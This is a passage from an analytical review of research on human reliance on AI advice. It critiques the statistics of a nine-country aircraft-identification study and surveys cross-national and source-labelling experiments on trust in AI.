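The score is a much weaker measure of skill. Someone who guessed on every image would get 2.5 out of five right on average, and would have a one in 32 chance of getting all five. The actual average was 2.65. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.21, compared with 1.12 if everyone had guessed. If the images were equally hard, about four fifths of the variation in scores would be due to luck.

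Many people with a perfect score had therefore probably been lucky, and the feedback encouraged them to think they could do the task. If that led them to keep their own answers, they were overconfident. Better judgement alone can't explain why switching fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

The low scores also matter for the choice of respondents, since the study is about national security and almost none of the respondents would ever make national security decisions. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public by arguing that it is often a good proxy for elites when no theory predicts a difference between them, and that AI is too new for elites to have decades of experience with it. They also note that fairly junior military personnel identify aircraft, not officials in the White House. Elites in nine countries would also have been hard to recruit, and differences particular to each country's elites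 might have made the results harder to compare.

These are fair reasons for not surveying ministers and generals. The argument about junior personnel is less convincing, because people who identify aircraft for a living are trained to do it. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would do this work, but at least on the practice images, West Point cadets got 77 per cent right, against 53 per cent for the nine-country sample. People who are close to guessing have little to lose by taking advice, so their switching rate is a poor estimate of what a trained observer would do.

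### Does trust in AI make people follow it?

After the ten rounds, respondents said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. Most were fairly positive, with 73 per cent agreeing that AI has many beneficial applications, 62 per cent finding it exciting and 46 per cent thinking it more accurate than humans on balance. But 43 per cent called it dangerous and 36 per cent sinister. The answers add up to a trust score from 0 to 28, which averaged 16.

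Horowitz and Kahn report that trust changed how people responded to the testing description. Respondents with below-average trust switched about as often for an unfinished algorithm as for a tested one, while those with above-average trust switched substantially more often for the tested one. The researchers conclude that evidence about a system's testing influences people only once they have overcome their distrust.

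That may be right, but inattention could produce the same pattern. Someone hurrying through the survey would score 14 out of 28 by ticking "neither agree nor disagree" seven times, or 15 by agreeing with everything, because four of the statements are favourable and three are not. The median is 16, so both kinds of careless respondent land in the low-trust half. They are also the least likely to notice whether an algorithm has finished its training. Checking whether people remembered the description would have helped settle this.

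The evidence for the simpler claim, that people who trust AI follow it more, is weaker still. According to the preprint's conclusion, people with more positive attitudes to AI are more likely to accept its recommendation over a human analyst's. However, the chart of trust against switching covers only AI advice, so it can't support a comparison with the analyst. Four of the regressions, which also cover only AI advice, include a score for attitudes to AI. Its coefficient is negative in all four and significant at the 5 per cent level in one. If a higher score means a more positive attitude, as it does on the trust scale, people who liked AI more switched to its advice slightly less often than others with the same background.

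These regressions count against the prediction that more trust brings more reliance. They don't show that trust has no effect, because they hold background in AI constant, and people with more background tend to have more trust.

### Measuring background in AI

The study is best known for its finding about background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining three scores into an index from 0 to 1.

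- **Familiarity** counts for two fifths. It depends on the respondent's exposure to the topic, from never having heard of AI, through hearing about it from the news or friends, to working on it.
- **Experience** also counts for two fifths. It depends on whether respondents could program, which applications they had used (a translation website, say, or a digital assistant) and whether they realised that these use AI.
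- **Knowledge** counts for one fifth and comes from two quiz questions. One asked which types of artificial intelligence there are, and the right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The other asked respondents to tick every correct statement in a list.

Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions right. Horowitz and Kahn say this is why they gave knowledge less weight, which suggests that they chose the weights after seeing the answers. The quiz also seems a questionable test of expertise. One statement in the list describes AI as software or a machine "that researchers think could eventually emulate the human mind", which a machine-learning engineer could reasonably tick or leave blank.

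### The curve

For AI advice, the researchers then modelled the chance of switching against each of the scores, including the square of the score so that the line could bend. On all four lines, the chance of switching rises and then falls as the score increases.

| Score | Switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
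| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate their ability. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while those who know a little think they understand it, don't see its limits, and follow it too readily. People who know a lot can tell when to follow it. The researchers draw on work by the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning on the "beginner's bubble", a surge in overconfidence when people start learning something.

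The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain part. The coefficients for the background index are 1.289 for the score and −1.547 for its square, so the fitted line peaks at

1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42.

Three quarters of respondents scored below 0.31. Starting from 20 per cent at a score of zero, the same coefficients give these switching rates:

| Background index | Who scores this | Fitted switching rate |
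|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lowest scorers | 20% |
| 0.20 | The median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters of respondents score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | The peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | The highest scorer in the preprint's summary table | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

The headline figure of 16 per cent is the fitted rate at a score of 1, which no respondent reached. At the highest score anyone reached, the fitted rate is about 19 per cent, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. The fitted rate rises with the score over the range that includes the great majority of respondents.

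The significant squared term shows that the line bends, but it doesn't prove that switching ever falls. If switching rose with background and then levelled off, the squared term would also be negative, and the fitted curve would still fall on the right because this kind of curve is symmetrical around its peak. To establish a peak, the researchers would have to look separately at people above it and show that their switching falls as background increases, but they don't report such a test. The model also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, presumably because many respondents skipped the question about their politics or answered "don't know" to the statements about AI.

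The raw averages also give some support for a peak. When Horowitz and Kahn plotted them without fitting a formula, switching rose, peaked near the average background score (about 0.2), and levelled off at a lower rate. But the model puts the peak at 0.42. Because the peak moves that far between two analyses of the same data, the curve isn't reliable enough to identify which people are at risk.

The switching rate is also imprecise for people with the highest knowledge score. The 25 people who answered both questions correctly saw AI advice in only about 110 rounds in total, so their rate could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

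### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Even if the curve has the shape that Horowitz and Kahn describe, it does not measure automation bias or algorithm aversion, because the outcome is switching, and switches to correct and wrong advice count the same. A group that switches in 25 per cent of rounds may be following errors in the advice or correcting its own mistakes.

The researchers' labels seem inconsistent at the two ends of the curve. They call it mild algorithm aversion when people with the least background switched in 20 per cent of rounds, but appropriate reliance when people with the most background switched in 16 per cent, or 19 per cent at the highest score anyone reached. If 20 per cent is too little, it is hard to see how 16 per cent can be about right. The experts might have been better at choosing when to switch, but the total number of switches can't show that.

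If the curve reflects what people believe about AI, it should disappear or change when the advice comes from a human analyst. The study has 40,255 rounds with an analyst's advice, but Horowitz and Kahn report the curve only for the algorithm. Without that comparison, lack of interest in the survey could also explain the low rate among people with the lowest background scores. Uninterested people may answer "I don't know" to questions about AI, which lowers their background score, and may also confirm every first answer because that is the quickest way to the next screen.

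To find a Dunning-Kruger effect, researchers have to compare how well people think they do with how well they actually do. In the aircraft study, the researchers asked participants about their exposure to AI and gave them a short quiz, but did not ask how well they thought they understood AI. They inferred overconfidence from the switching rate.

*Knowing About Knowing* made the direct comparison, with 249 people who solved logic problems with advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse. The team suspects that this second group began to feel superior to the AI after learning how good they were.

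These results don't refute Horowitz and Kahn, because people can be overconfident about different things. Overrating your own skill at a task is a reason to ignore the AI, while overrating your understanding of AI could be a reason to follow it. The Dunning-Kruger effect therefore can't predict whether people will rely on AI too much or too little unless we specify what they are overconfident about. In the aircraft task, the same person could have both kinds of overconfidence.

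The effect itself may also be unreliable. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) notes that psychologists still dispute how to measure and interpret it. Koch also describes experiments in which people solved law-school admission problems with the help of a language model. They overestimated their scores, but the usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate the most, weakened or disappeared. The review is one researcher's synthesis, and the participants were using a chatbot rather than judging a recommendation, so this is only a reason for caution about applying the classic curve to AI.

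### Did people with more background switch more wisely?

In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn do take account of whether the advice was right. They scored a switch from a wrong answer to a right one on correct advice as 100, and a switch from a right answer to a wrong one on incorrect advice as 0. The average score is therefore the percentage of these switches that were improvements. They calculated it separately for people who got at least three of the five practice images right, whom they classed as self-confident, and for everyone else.

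In the less confident group, the percentage rose with background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. This is the study's best evidence that people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to follow it.

The calculation leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, whether they rejected correct advice or wrong advice, so it measures only part of appropriate reliance on an aid.

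The percentage of switches that are improvements also depends on how accurate the first answers were. Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong. If someone accepts every recommendation that contradicts them, without knowing which ones are right, the share of their switches that are improvements equals the share of their first answers that were wrong. That share is 50 per cent for someone who is right half the time alone, and rises to 60 per cent for someone who is right only 40 per cent of the time. People who are worse at identifying aircraft therefore look better at using advice on this measure.

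Low accuracy on first answers could explain the whole rise to 70 per cent only if about 30 per cent of those answers were right. That would be worse than guessing and is unlikely in a large group, so some real discernment is plausible. But few respondents had a lot of background in AI, and even fewer of them had also done badly during practice. In a group that small, a few lucky switches could change the average substantially.

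A better test would compare, at each level of AI background, how often people switch when contradicting advice is right and when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues later did part of this with the cadets and the youngest university-educated respondents from the nine countries. Using only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, they found that background in AI did not predict who followed its advice. However, they fitted a straight line, which can miss a pattern where following the AI rises with background and then falls.

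## Do people in different countries rely on AI advice differently?

Although about 1,000 people in each country did the same task in the nine-country aircraft study, Horowitz and Kahn used country only as a control, not to compare automation bias between countries. Their regressions include country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline switching rate, with the United States as the reference. This keeps differences between countries, such as Sweden and South Korea, from distorting the estimated effect of education or of the testing description. The preprint doesn't report the baselines, so readers can't tell whether people in Japan switched more often than people in France.

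Other researchers have compared countries. Some asked people how much they trust AI, some asked who should make a decision, and some recorded what people did after getting advice. Attitudes differ a good deal between countries, but differences in behaviour look smaller or less consistent. None of the comparisons below measured over-reliance, because none gave people advice that was demonstrably right or wrong.

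### How far apart could the nine countries be?

The preprint's results put a rough ceiling of about five percentage points on the standard deviation of national switching rates. The regression for AI advice explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching, and at a switching rate of 23 per cent the variance is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. Even if country accounted for the whole 1.5 per cent, the variance between national rates would be 0.015 × 0.177 = 0.0027, which has a square root of about 0.05.

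That allows only weak predictions of what any one person will do, but it still allows sizeable gaps between countries. With a standard deviation of four or five points between countries, the highest and lowest of nine could easily be more than ten points apart, about three times the gap between women and men.

Chance also produces gaps. If each person contributes one round, the 95 per cent margin of error for a country's switching rate p, with n people, is

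1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

At a rate of 23 per cent this gives:

| People per country | Margin for one country | Margin for the gap between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16.5 points | ±23 points |
| 100 | ±8.2 points | ±12 points |
| 400 | ±4.1 points | ±5.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.6 points | ±3.7 points |

With 100 people per country, rates of 18 and 28 per cent are compatible with no true difference between the countries. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap between 23 and 26 per cent.

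Respondents in the aircraft study each saw AI advice in four or five rounds, so the margin for a country's overall switching rate is between 1.2 and 2.6 points, depending on how consistently each person behaves. The margin for one round per person is more realistic for the over-reliance rate, because each person had only about one usable round. Nine countries also make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were identical, a researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5 per cent level would expect one or two "significant" differences.

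A reliable difference in switching between countries would not be enough to show a difference in automation bias. People in a country with low practice scores should switch more because they have more to gain from advice. A fair comparison would give each country's over-reliance and under-reliance rates alongside its accuracy without advice.

### What people did with the advice

Apart from the aircraft study, the largest multi-country experiment on AI advice is *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which tested advice on moral questions with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Some of the advice was utilitarian, favouring the action with the best overall consequences, and some was deontological, following duties or rules even where breaking them would do more good. People generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They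 still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found a similar split between trust and influence, though they didn't compare countries. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. Given both results, national differences in trust may not reflect differences in reliance. The 12-country result pools all participants, however, so it doesn't rank the countries. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed correct answers, so changing one's mind after advice isn't necessarily an error.

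Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. They recruited 351 participants from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 302 from India. About three quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe. Participants played the operator of a drone system on either rescue missions or missions against terrorists. They had 30 seconds for each of eight decisions. An AI advised them on half of the decisions and a human expert on the other half. In some versions, the expert had already decided and the participant could overrule the decision. The three options for each decision forced participants to choose between saving the most people on average and having the best chance of saving anyone.

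OECD participants rated the AI adviser about half a point more capable than the human expert, while Indian participants rated the human about a quarter of a point more capable than the AI. On a seven-point scale, Indian participants held the AI nearly two points more responsible for the outcome than OECD participants did.

But neither group followed one kind of adviser more than the other. The estimated difference in how often participants followed human and AI advice was zero in the OECD group and one percentage point in the Indian group, with a margin of error of about four points. The regression estimates, averaged over the missions and scenarios, are that OECD participants rejected about 46 per cent of the advice and Indian participants about 47 per cent.

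This is the clearest case of attitudes differing between populations while reliance stays the same, but the samples were badly matched. The OECD participants were recruited through Prolific and the Indian participants through Mechanical Turk. The Indian participants were older (35 on average, against 25), less likely to be women (24 per cent against 58) and more likely to have studied mathematics (81 per cent against 36). Mismatches like these can hide a real national difference or create a false one. Agrawal and colleagues also describe the effect of the mission in two opposite ways. In their regression, OECD participants overruled advice six points more often on rescue missions, while Indian participants overruled it less often on those missions, though the Indian difference was not significant.

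The experts in the simulation never recommended a clearly bad option, so the study can't show whether either group would have caught a mistake.

#### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary kind of reliance, the use of AI drafts for work emails. Full-time employees in Japan and the United States wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote one without help. For the other two, they could press a button to get an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, as is common in American business writing, and the other was indirect and apologetic, as is common in Japan.

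The main analysis covers the 86 Japanese and 89 American participants who generated both drafts. These participants barely edited the drafts. Among the Japanese, the draft supplied 90 per cent of the words in the final email when its style was Japanese and 87 per cent when it was American. Among the Americans, the shares were 94 and 95 per cent respectively. The difference between styles was significant only for the Japanese. By this measure, Americans relied on AI slightly more than the Japanese did.

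But 96.6 per cent of the Japanese participants generated both drafts, compared with 64.0 per cent of the Americans, so the analysis leaves out the Americans least willing to use AI. Some of those who generated neither draft said they wanted to write what they really felt, or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If a skipped draft counts as zero, and people who generated only one draft kept as much of it as everyone else, AI drafts supplied about 86 per cent of the average Japanese email and 68 per cent of the average American one. The ranking of the two countries therefore depends on whether reliance means asking for a draft or keeping its text.

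Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants accepted 25 per cent of an AI's autocomplete suggestions and Americans accepted 19 per cent. These differences in uptake are real, but keeping a sentence the AI wrote is a commission error only if something is wrong with it. For example, a Japanese employee who sends a well-phrased AI draft may have saved ten minutes without any downside.

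#### Chatbots made to seem human

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on everyday topics such as food, then rated how human it seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

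Only the second experiment tested whether a humanlike design raises trust. It covered six of the countries, with 400 people in each. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation (a human name and emoji, informal language, uneven response times) and its sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). Participants then played a trust game for real money, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

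In the pooled sample, people entrusted almost the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Self-reported trust rose with humanlike design in Brazil and fell in Japan. The drop in Japan came from the version with a humanlike presentation but low sociability.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these country results exploratory. Each country had only 100 people per version, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. They also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance if the design had no effect anywhere. The Brazilian results are more persuasive than a single significant result would be, because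 reported trust, engagement and willingness to use the AI again all rose. The paper's abstract says that the humanlike design raised anthropomorphism in every country sampled, but for the full humanlike version the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

None of the participants received advice that they could accept or reject. Neither did those in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, in which 397 people in Japan played a different trust game, choosing whether to cooperate with a human or an AI partner. Their willingness to cooperate with AI partners differed from that of 403 Americans in an earlier dataset, but any change in attitudes between the two experiments would look like a national difference. Willingness to cooperate also doesn't measure reliance on advice, because people can treat a machine fairly without believing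 that it knows more than they do.

### What people say they would do

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) studied how 172 managers in seven countries responded to a vignette about a strategic decision. Managers from "tighter" cultures, where people enforce social norms more strictly, relied more on the AI's advice. In those cultures, a government endorsement of AI increased reliance further.

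The study averaged only about 25 managers per country. Each country also has a single tightness value, so the study has only seven values, however many managers answered. With so few, almost anything else that tight societies share, such as their typical industries or how early their companies adopted AI, could produce the same correlation.

Preferences about who should decide look more uniform across countries. In nationally representative surveys in six countries, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm in scenarios that mostly involved serious risks. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points. These answers don't predict whether people will follow advice. A patient may want a doctor to make the diagnosis and also hope that the doctor seriously considers the software's advice.

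Trust in algorithms also depends on the stakes. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, presented scenarios to 1,921 people in 20 countries. People with more statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more in low-stakes scenarios where the algorithm was familiar. How trusting a country appears can therefore depend on whether researchers ask about music recommendations or prison sentences. The sample averaged fewer than 100 people per country, so it is better suited to studying people in general than to comparing countries.

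### Trust in AI and democracy

The widest comparison covers only attitudes toward AI. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries from the winter of 2024–25. They compared each country's average responses with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. On average, people in more democratic countries accepted AI less, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less.

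The table gives the change in each average for every extra point on the democracy index.

| Outcome | Democracy alone | Holding AI literacy constant | Also holding demographics and income constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

Without controls, a country five points higher on the index scores 0.9 lower on trust, a large difference on a seven-point scale. With all controls included, the gap is 0.2 and no longer statistically significant, but the results for acceptance and trustworthiness remain significant.

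The pattern holds when China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt are excluded, so it doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. It also holds with two other democracy indices and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. However, the full model estimates 11 effects from 47 countries, or about four countries per effect, so the exact size of the remaining association is uncertain. Kiss and Rosa-García say the results are correlations and don't show that democracy makes people sceptical.

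Relative trust in AI may differ less between countries than absolute trust. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that respondents in both China and the United States trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted distant people. This matters for advice because the practical question is usually whether someone prefers an AI's recommendation to a colleague's or to their own judgement.

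### Why national averages are hard to compare

Some people agree more readily than others with any statement, and this habit can differ between countries. In all the trust questions that Kiss and Rosa-García quote, such as how willing people are to "trust AI systems", a higher answer means more trust. If people in one country habitually answer one point higher, their average trust score rises by one point, which is more than the raw gap of 0.9 between countries five points apart on the democracy index. The same habit would raise people's ratings of their own AI skills, and so make AI literacy look like a cause of trust.

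Horowitz and Kahn's attitude scale is less affected by a tendency to agree with statements because it has nearly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones. Someone who marks one step more agreement on all seven statements gains only one point out of 28. Behavioural measures avoid the problem almost entirely because respondents keep or change an answer instead of rating their agreement.

Translation can affect behaviour as well as attitudes. The aircraft study described an unfinished aid as "still undergoing testing". If that phrase sounded like routine maintenance in one language and like a warning in another, people would seem to differ in how they respond to evidence when they had read different descriptions. Sakai and colleagues took more care than most, using back-translation and having native speakers correct unnatural phrasing. Even so, their measure of retained words is hard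 to compare across languages, because written Japanese has no spaces between words, so the count depends on where the researcher divides the text.

An online panel can come close to representing the adult population in a country where nearly everyone is online, but elsewhere it tends to over-represent educated city dwellers, who may also know more about AI. In the aircraft study, YouGov surveyed the United States and Russia, and Deltapoll surveyed the other seven countries, so a gap between Americans and Britons could partly reflect differences in how the two companies recruit and pay their panels.

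Quality checks can also make samples from different countries less comparable. In their first experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues removed 481 people for inattention or other quality problems and kept 1,100. Removing them was sensible, but if careless respondents were more common in some countries, the people who remained there were a more select group.

Country averages can also mislead about individuals. Suppose that people in one country average 4 on a trust scale and switch in 20 per cent of rounds, while people in another average 5 and switch in 26 per cent. A chart of the two countries would show reliance rising with trust. But within each country, the people who trust AI most may switch slightly less often than others. Horowitz and Kahn found a hint of this pattern when they held country constant. So an employer can't use the 47-country result to predict how a particular employee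 will treat a recommendation.

### Individualism and religion

Psychologists often explain differences between East and West by individualism, or how much people define themselves by their own traits and goals instead of their relationships. It seems natural that individualists would keep their own judgement and people in collectivist societies would accept outside advice more readily. The greater use of email drafts in Japan and the higher acceptance of autocomplete suggestions in India both fit this explanation.

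Other results fit the individualism explanation badly. Indian and OECD participants rejected drone advice about equally often. When Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism to their regressions, democracy was still associated with both acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, and they found little sign that individualism affected this association. The index doesn't cover all 47 countries, which weakens the test. In the chatbot experiments, Japan and South Korea, two standard examples of collectivist societies, grouped with the United States and Germany.

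In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) propose that religion and history explain why Eastern and Western attitudes to machines differ. Shinto, which most Japanese people practise in some form, holds that spirits inhabit natural things, and Buddhism also places people alongside other beings. Christianity and later Western philosophy set humans apart. On this account, machines fit easily into the Eastern worldview, while Westerners see them as outsiders and rivals.

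The chatbot experiments are a fairly direct test, and the result in Japan was the opposite of what was predicted. Japanese participants were among those who saw the chatbot as less human, and humanlike presentation lowered their reported trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people used to humanlike machines may have higher standards and notice fakery sooner. That could be right, but if familiarity with robots can make people either warmer or cooler towards them, the explanation predicts very little. The countries where people saw the chatbot as most human were Muslim, Hindu and Christian, and they differed from the other four in having lower incomes. Yam and colleagues themselves report that direct comparisons of East and West have found differences in both directions.

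### Cultural tightness

People in tight cultures have a more specific reason to follow advice. They expect penalties for breaking norms, so a recommendation from an approved system may feel like an instruction, and following it protects whoever makes the decision. This would explain why a government endorsement influenced managers more in tighter cultures.

Tightness could also explain the Japanese emails, since an employee anxious about offending a superior has good reason to start from a polished draft. But the Japanese participants edited the American-style draft more heavily than the Japanese-style one. They were following their workplace norms, and they followed the AI where it conformed to them. If tightness works this way, it should increase reliance on AI where institutions approve of AI and reduce it where they don't, so a general ranking of countries by automation bias would make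 little sense. The evidence for tightness is limited to an imagined decision in seven countries.

### Familiarity with AI

Familiarity with AI is the explanation with the strongest support in the attitude data. In the 47-country survey, holding AI literacy constant removes about 70 per cent of the association between democracy and trust in AI. People in emerging economies report more trust in AI and use it more. In the six-country surveys, people who had good experiences with algorithms were less inclined to prefer a human. It is unclear whether familiarity causes trust, because people who trust AI will also use it more and learn more about it.

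The evidence is weaker for behaviour. In the aircraft study, people with more background in AI switched slightly more, at least over most of the range. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people who had used AI more were no more likely to see the chatbot as human. More familiarity might also help people judge better when to follow AI without changing how often they follow it, and that could not show up in a comparison of national trust scores.

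If familiarity matters, national differences won't last. A country where people were unusually cautious in the 2022 aircraft survey may simply have adopted AI later, and the gap with other countries could have closed or reversed since.

### Distrust of human institutions

People may think better of an algorithm where they expect officials, judges or doctors to be biased or corrupt. Yam and colleagues describe an experiment in Singapore in which people became more willing to let an algorithm make healthcare decisions after reading about unequal access to care. This may also explain why trust in AI is higher in less democratic countries, if citizens there have more reason to distrust the people in charge.

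But a low democracy score doesn't mean that citizens distrust their institutions. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which respondents in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than those in full democracies did, and also viewed AI more positively. That is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them, or that deference to authority extends to machines.

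A person who defers to authority should follow an AI and a human official about equally, whereas a person who distrusts officials should follow the AI more. The drone experiment found no preference between AI and human advisers in India or the OECD countries, but its human adviser was an anonymous expert whom participants had no particular reason to distrust. To separate deference from distrust, researchers would have to give people the same recommendation from an AI and from a named public body, in countries with high and low trust in that body.

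## Does the way advice is described change how people use it?

People usually change how they use advice when its description includes how accurate it is. Descriptions that leave out accuracy affect reliance much less, though they often change how much people say they trust the adviser.

A description of advice can reasonably change how people use it if it changes how accurate they believe the advice is. In a task with two options, someone who is 70 per cent sure of an answer should switch to an AI aid's answer if they believe the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, but keep their own if they believe it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Responding differently to two descriptions is clearly a mistake only when they mean the same thing, as "an 80 per cent chance of success" and "a 20 per cent chance of failure" do.

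A source label is harder to classify. The word "AI" gives no error rate, but people may believe that machines are better or worse than humans at the task. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates such beliefs from plain dislike. In the model, a person judges an answer by combining what they expect from its source with what they can see of its quality. The gap between their judgements of a human's answer and an identical AI answer is

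gap = w × (expected human ability − expected AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans).

Here w is the weight the person gives to expectations, and it shrinks towards zero as quality becomes easier to see. Someone who thinks humans are ten points better on a quality scale will mark the AI's answer down by five points when w is a half, and by 2.5 when it is a quarter. A dislike worth three points lowers the AI's rating by three points whatever the value of w. So beliefs explain a gap that closes when people can check the answer, while dislike explains one that remains.

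Antoniou tested whether the stated source of an answer affects how people judge it. The 349 participants, all in the UK, earned 50 pence each time they correctly judged whether an answer to an economics question was right. Some questions had a clear mathematical answer and others needed judgement. Everyone saw the same answers, but some people were told they came from economists, some were told they came from AI chatbots, and others were told nothing about the source. The label made no significant difference for either kind of question. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou could also rule out a gap of about 15 percentage points or more in the share of answers that people marked correct, but not a smaller one.

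### AI or human?

In their first study, Landes and colleagues tested the effect of the adviser's label by giving 189 people in the UK the same advice under one of two names. Participants read six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed 200 dollars or break the promise and sell it online for 300. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants read that the adviser was ChatGPT, and others that it was Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked on a 100-point slider what the person in the dilemma should do.

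People who got selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than people who got altruistic advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a philosopher or ChatGPT changed this effect by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. The study is too small to establish that advice is equally persuasive under both labels, because the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

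Face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person, is closer to the aircraft task. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, describe a 2020 experiment by Howard and colleagues in which participants trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's but performed similarly with either. They may still have relied on the two sources differently, because someone who follows more of both the good and the bad advice can end up with the same score.

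*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looks at reliance more directly by reanalysing data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022). Participants gave an opinion, saw the same advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and answered again. They changed their opinions by similar amounts under the two labels, which the reanalysis treats as suggestive evidence. Switching rates in the aircraft task were also similar, with a difference of about half a percentage point between the algorithm and the analyst.

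The way advice is described changes people's ratings of it more than their behaviour. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that when AI-written financial advice was labelled "Expert", people rated its overall quality and its fit to the situation about half a standard deviation higher than when it had no label. Labels had much less effect on ratings of advice written in an expert's style. Participants rated advice for invented scenarios and did not have to invest based on their opinions.

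To isolate the effect of a label, an experiment must give some people the same advice with a different label or none. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design in which one group sees the true source, another sees no source, and a third sees a false one, with AI-written text attributed to an expert or an expert's text attributed to AI.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. Participants chatted briefly with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. They then saw an "AI estimate" that the researchers had set above or below their prediction. People were less confident afterwards, and the drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. The experiment does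 not appear to have compared different ways of describing the advice.

The experiment can't show that the AI label contributed to the drop in confidence, because no group got the same estimate from a person. Disagreement from any competent adviser is a reason to be less sure, and someone who keeps an answer the adviser has just contradicted has more reason for doubt than someone who adopts the adviser's answer. There was also no group without advice, so some of the drop may come from asking people twice.

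Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that labels had mixed effects. In one experiment, knowing that an AI had written advice encouraging dishonesty made little difference to how much people followed it. In another, participants on fixed pay used an algorithm more when the experimenters described it as "human-augmented". On a truck-sharing platform, drivers responded less to a voice chatbot that said at the start that it was an AI, but they were deciding whether to deal with a machine at all, not weighing its advice. The review is selective and doesn't calculate an average effect. Its main conclusion about labels is that they show who produced an output but not whether people should rely on it.

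### Why the effect of a label varies

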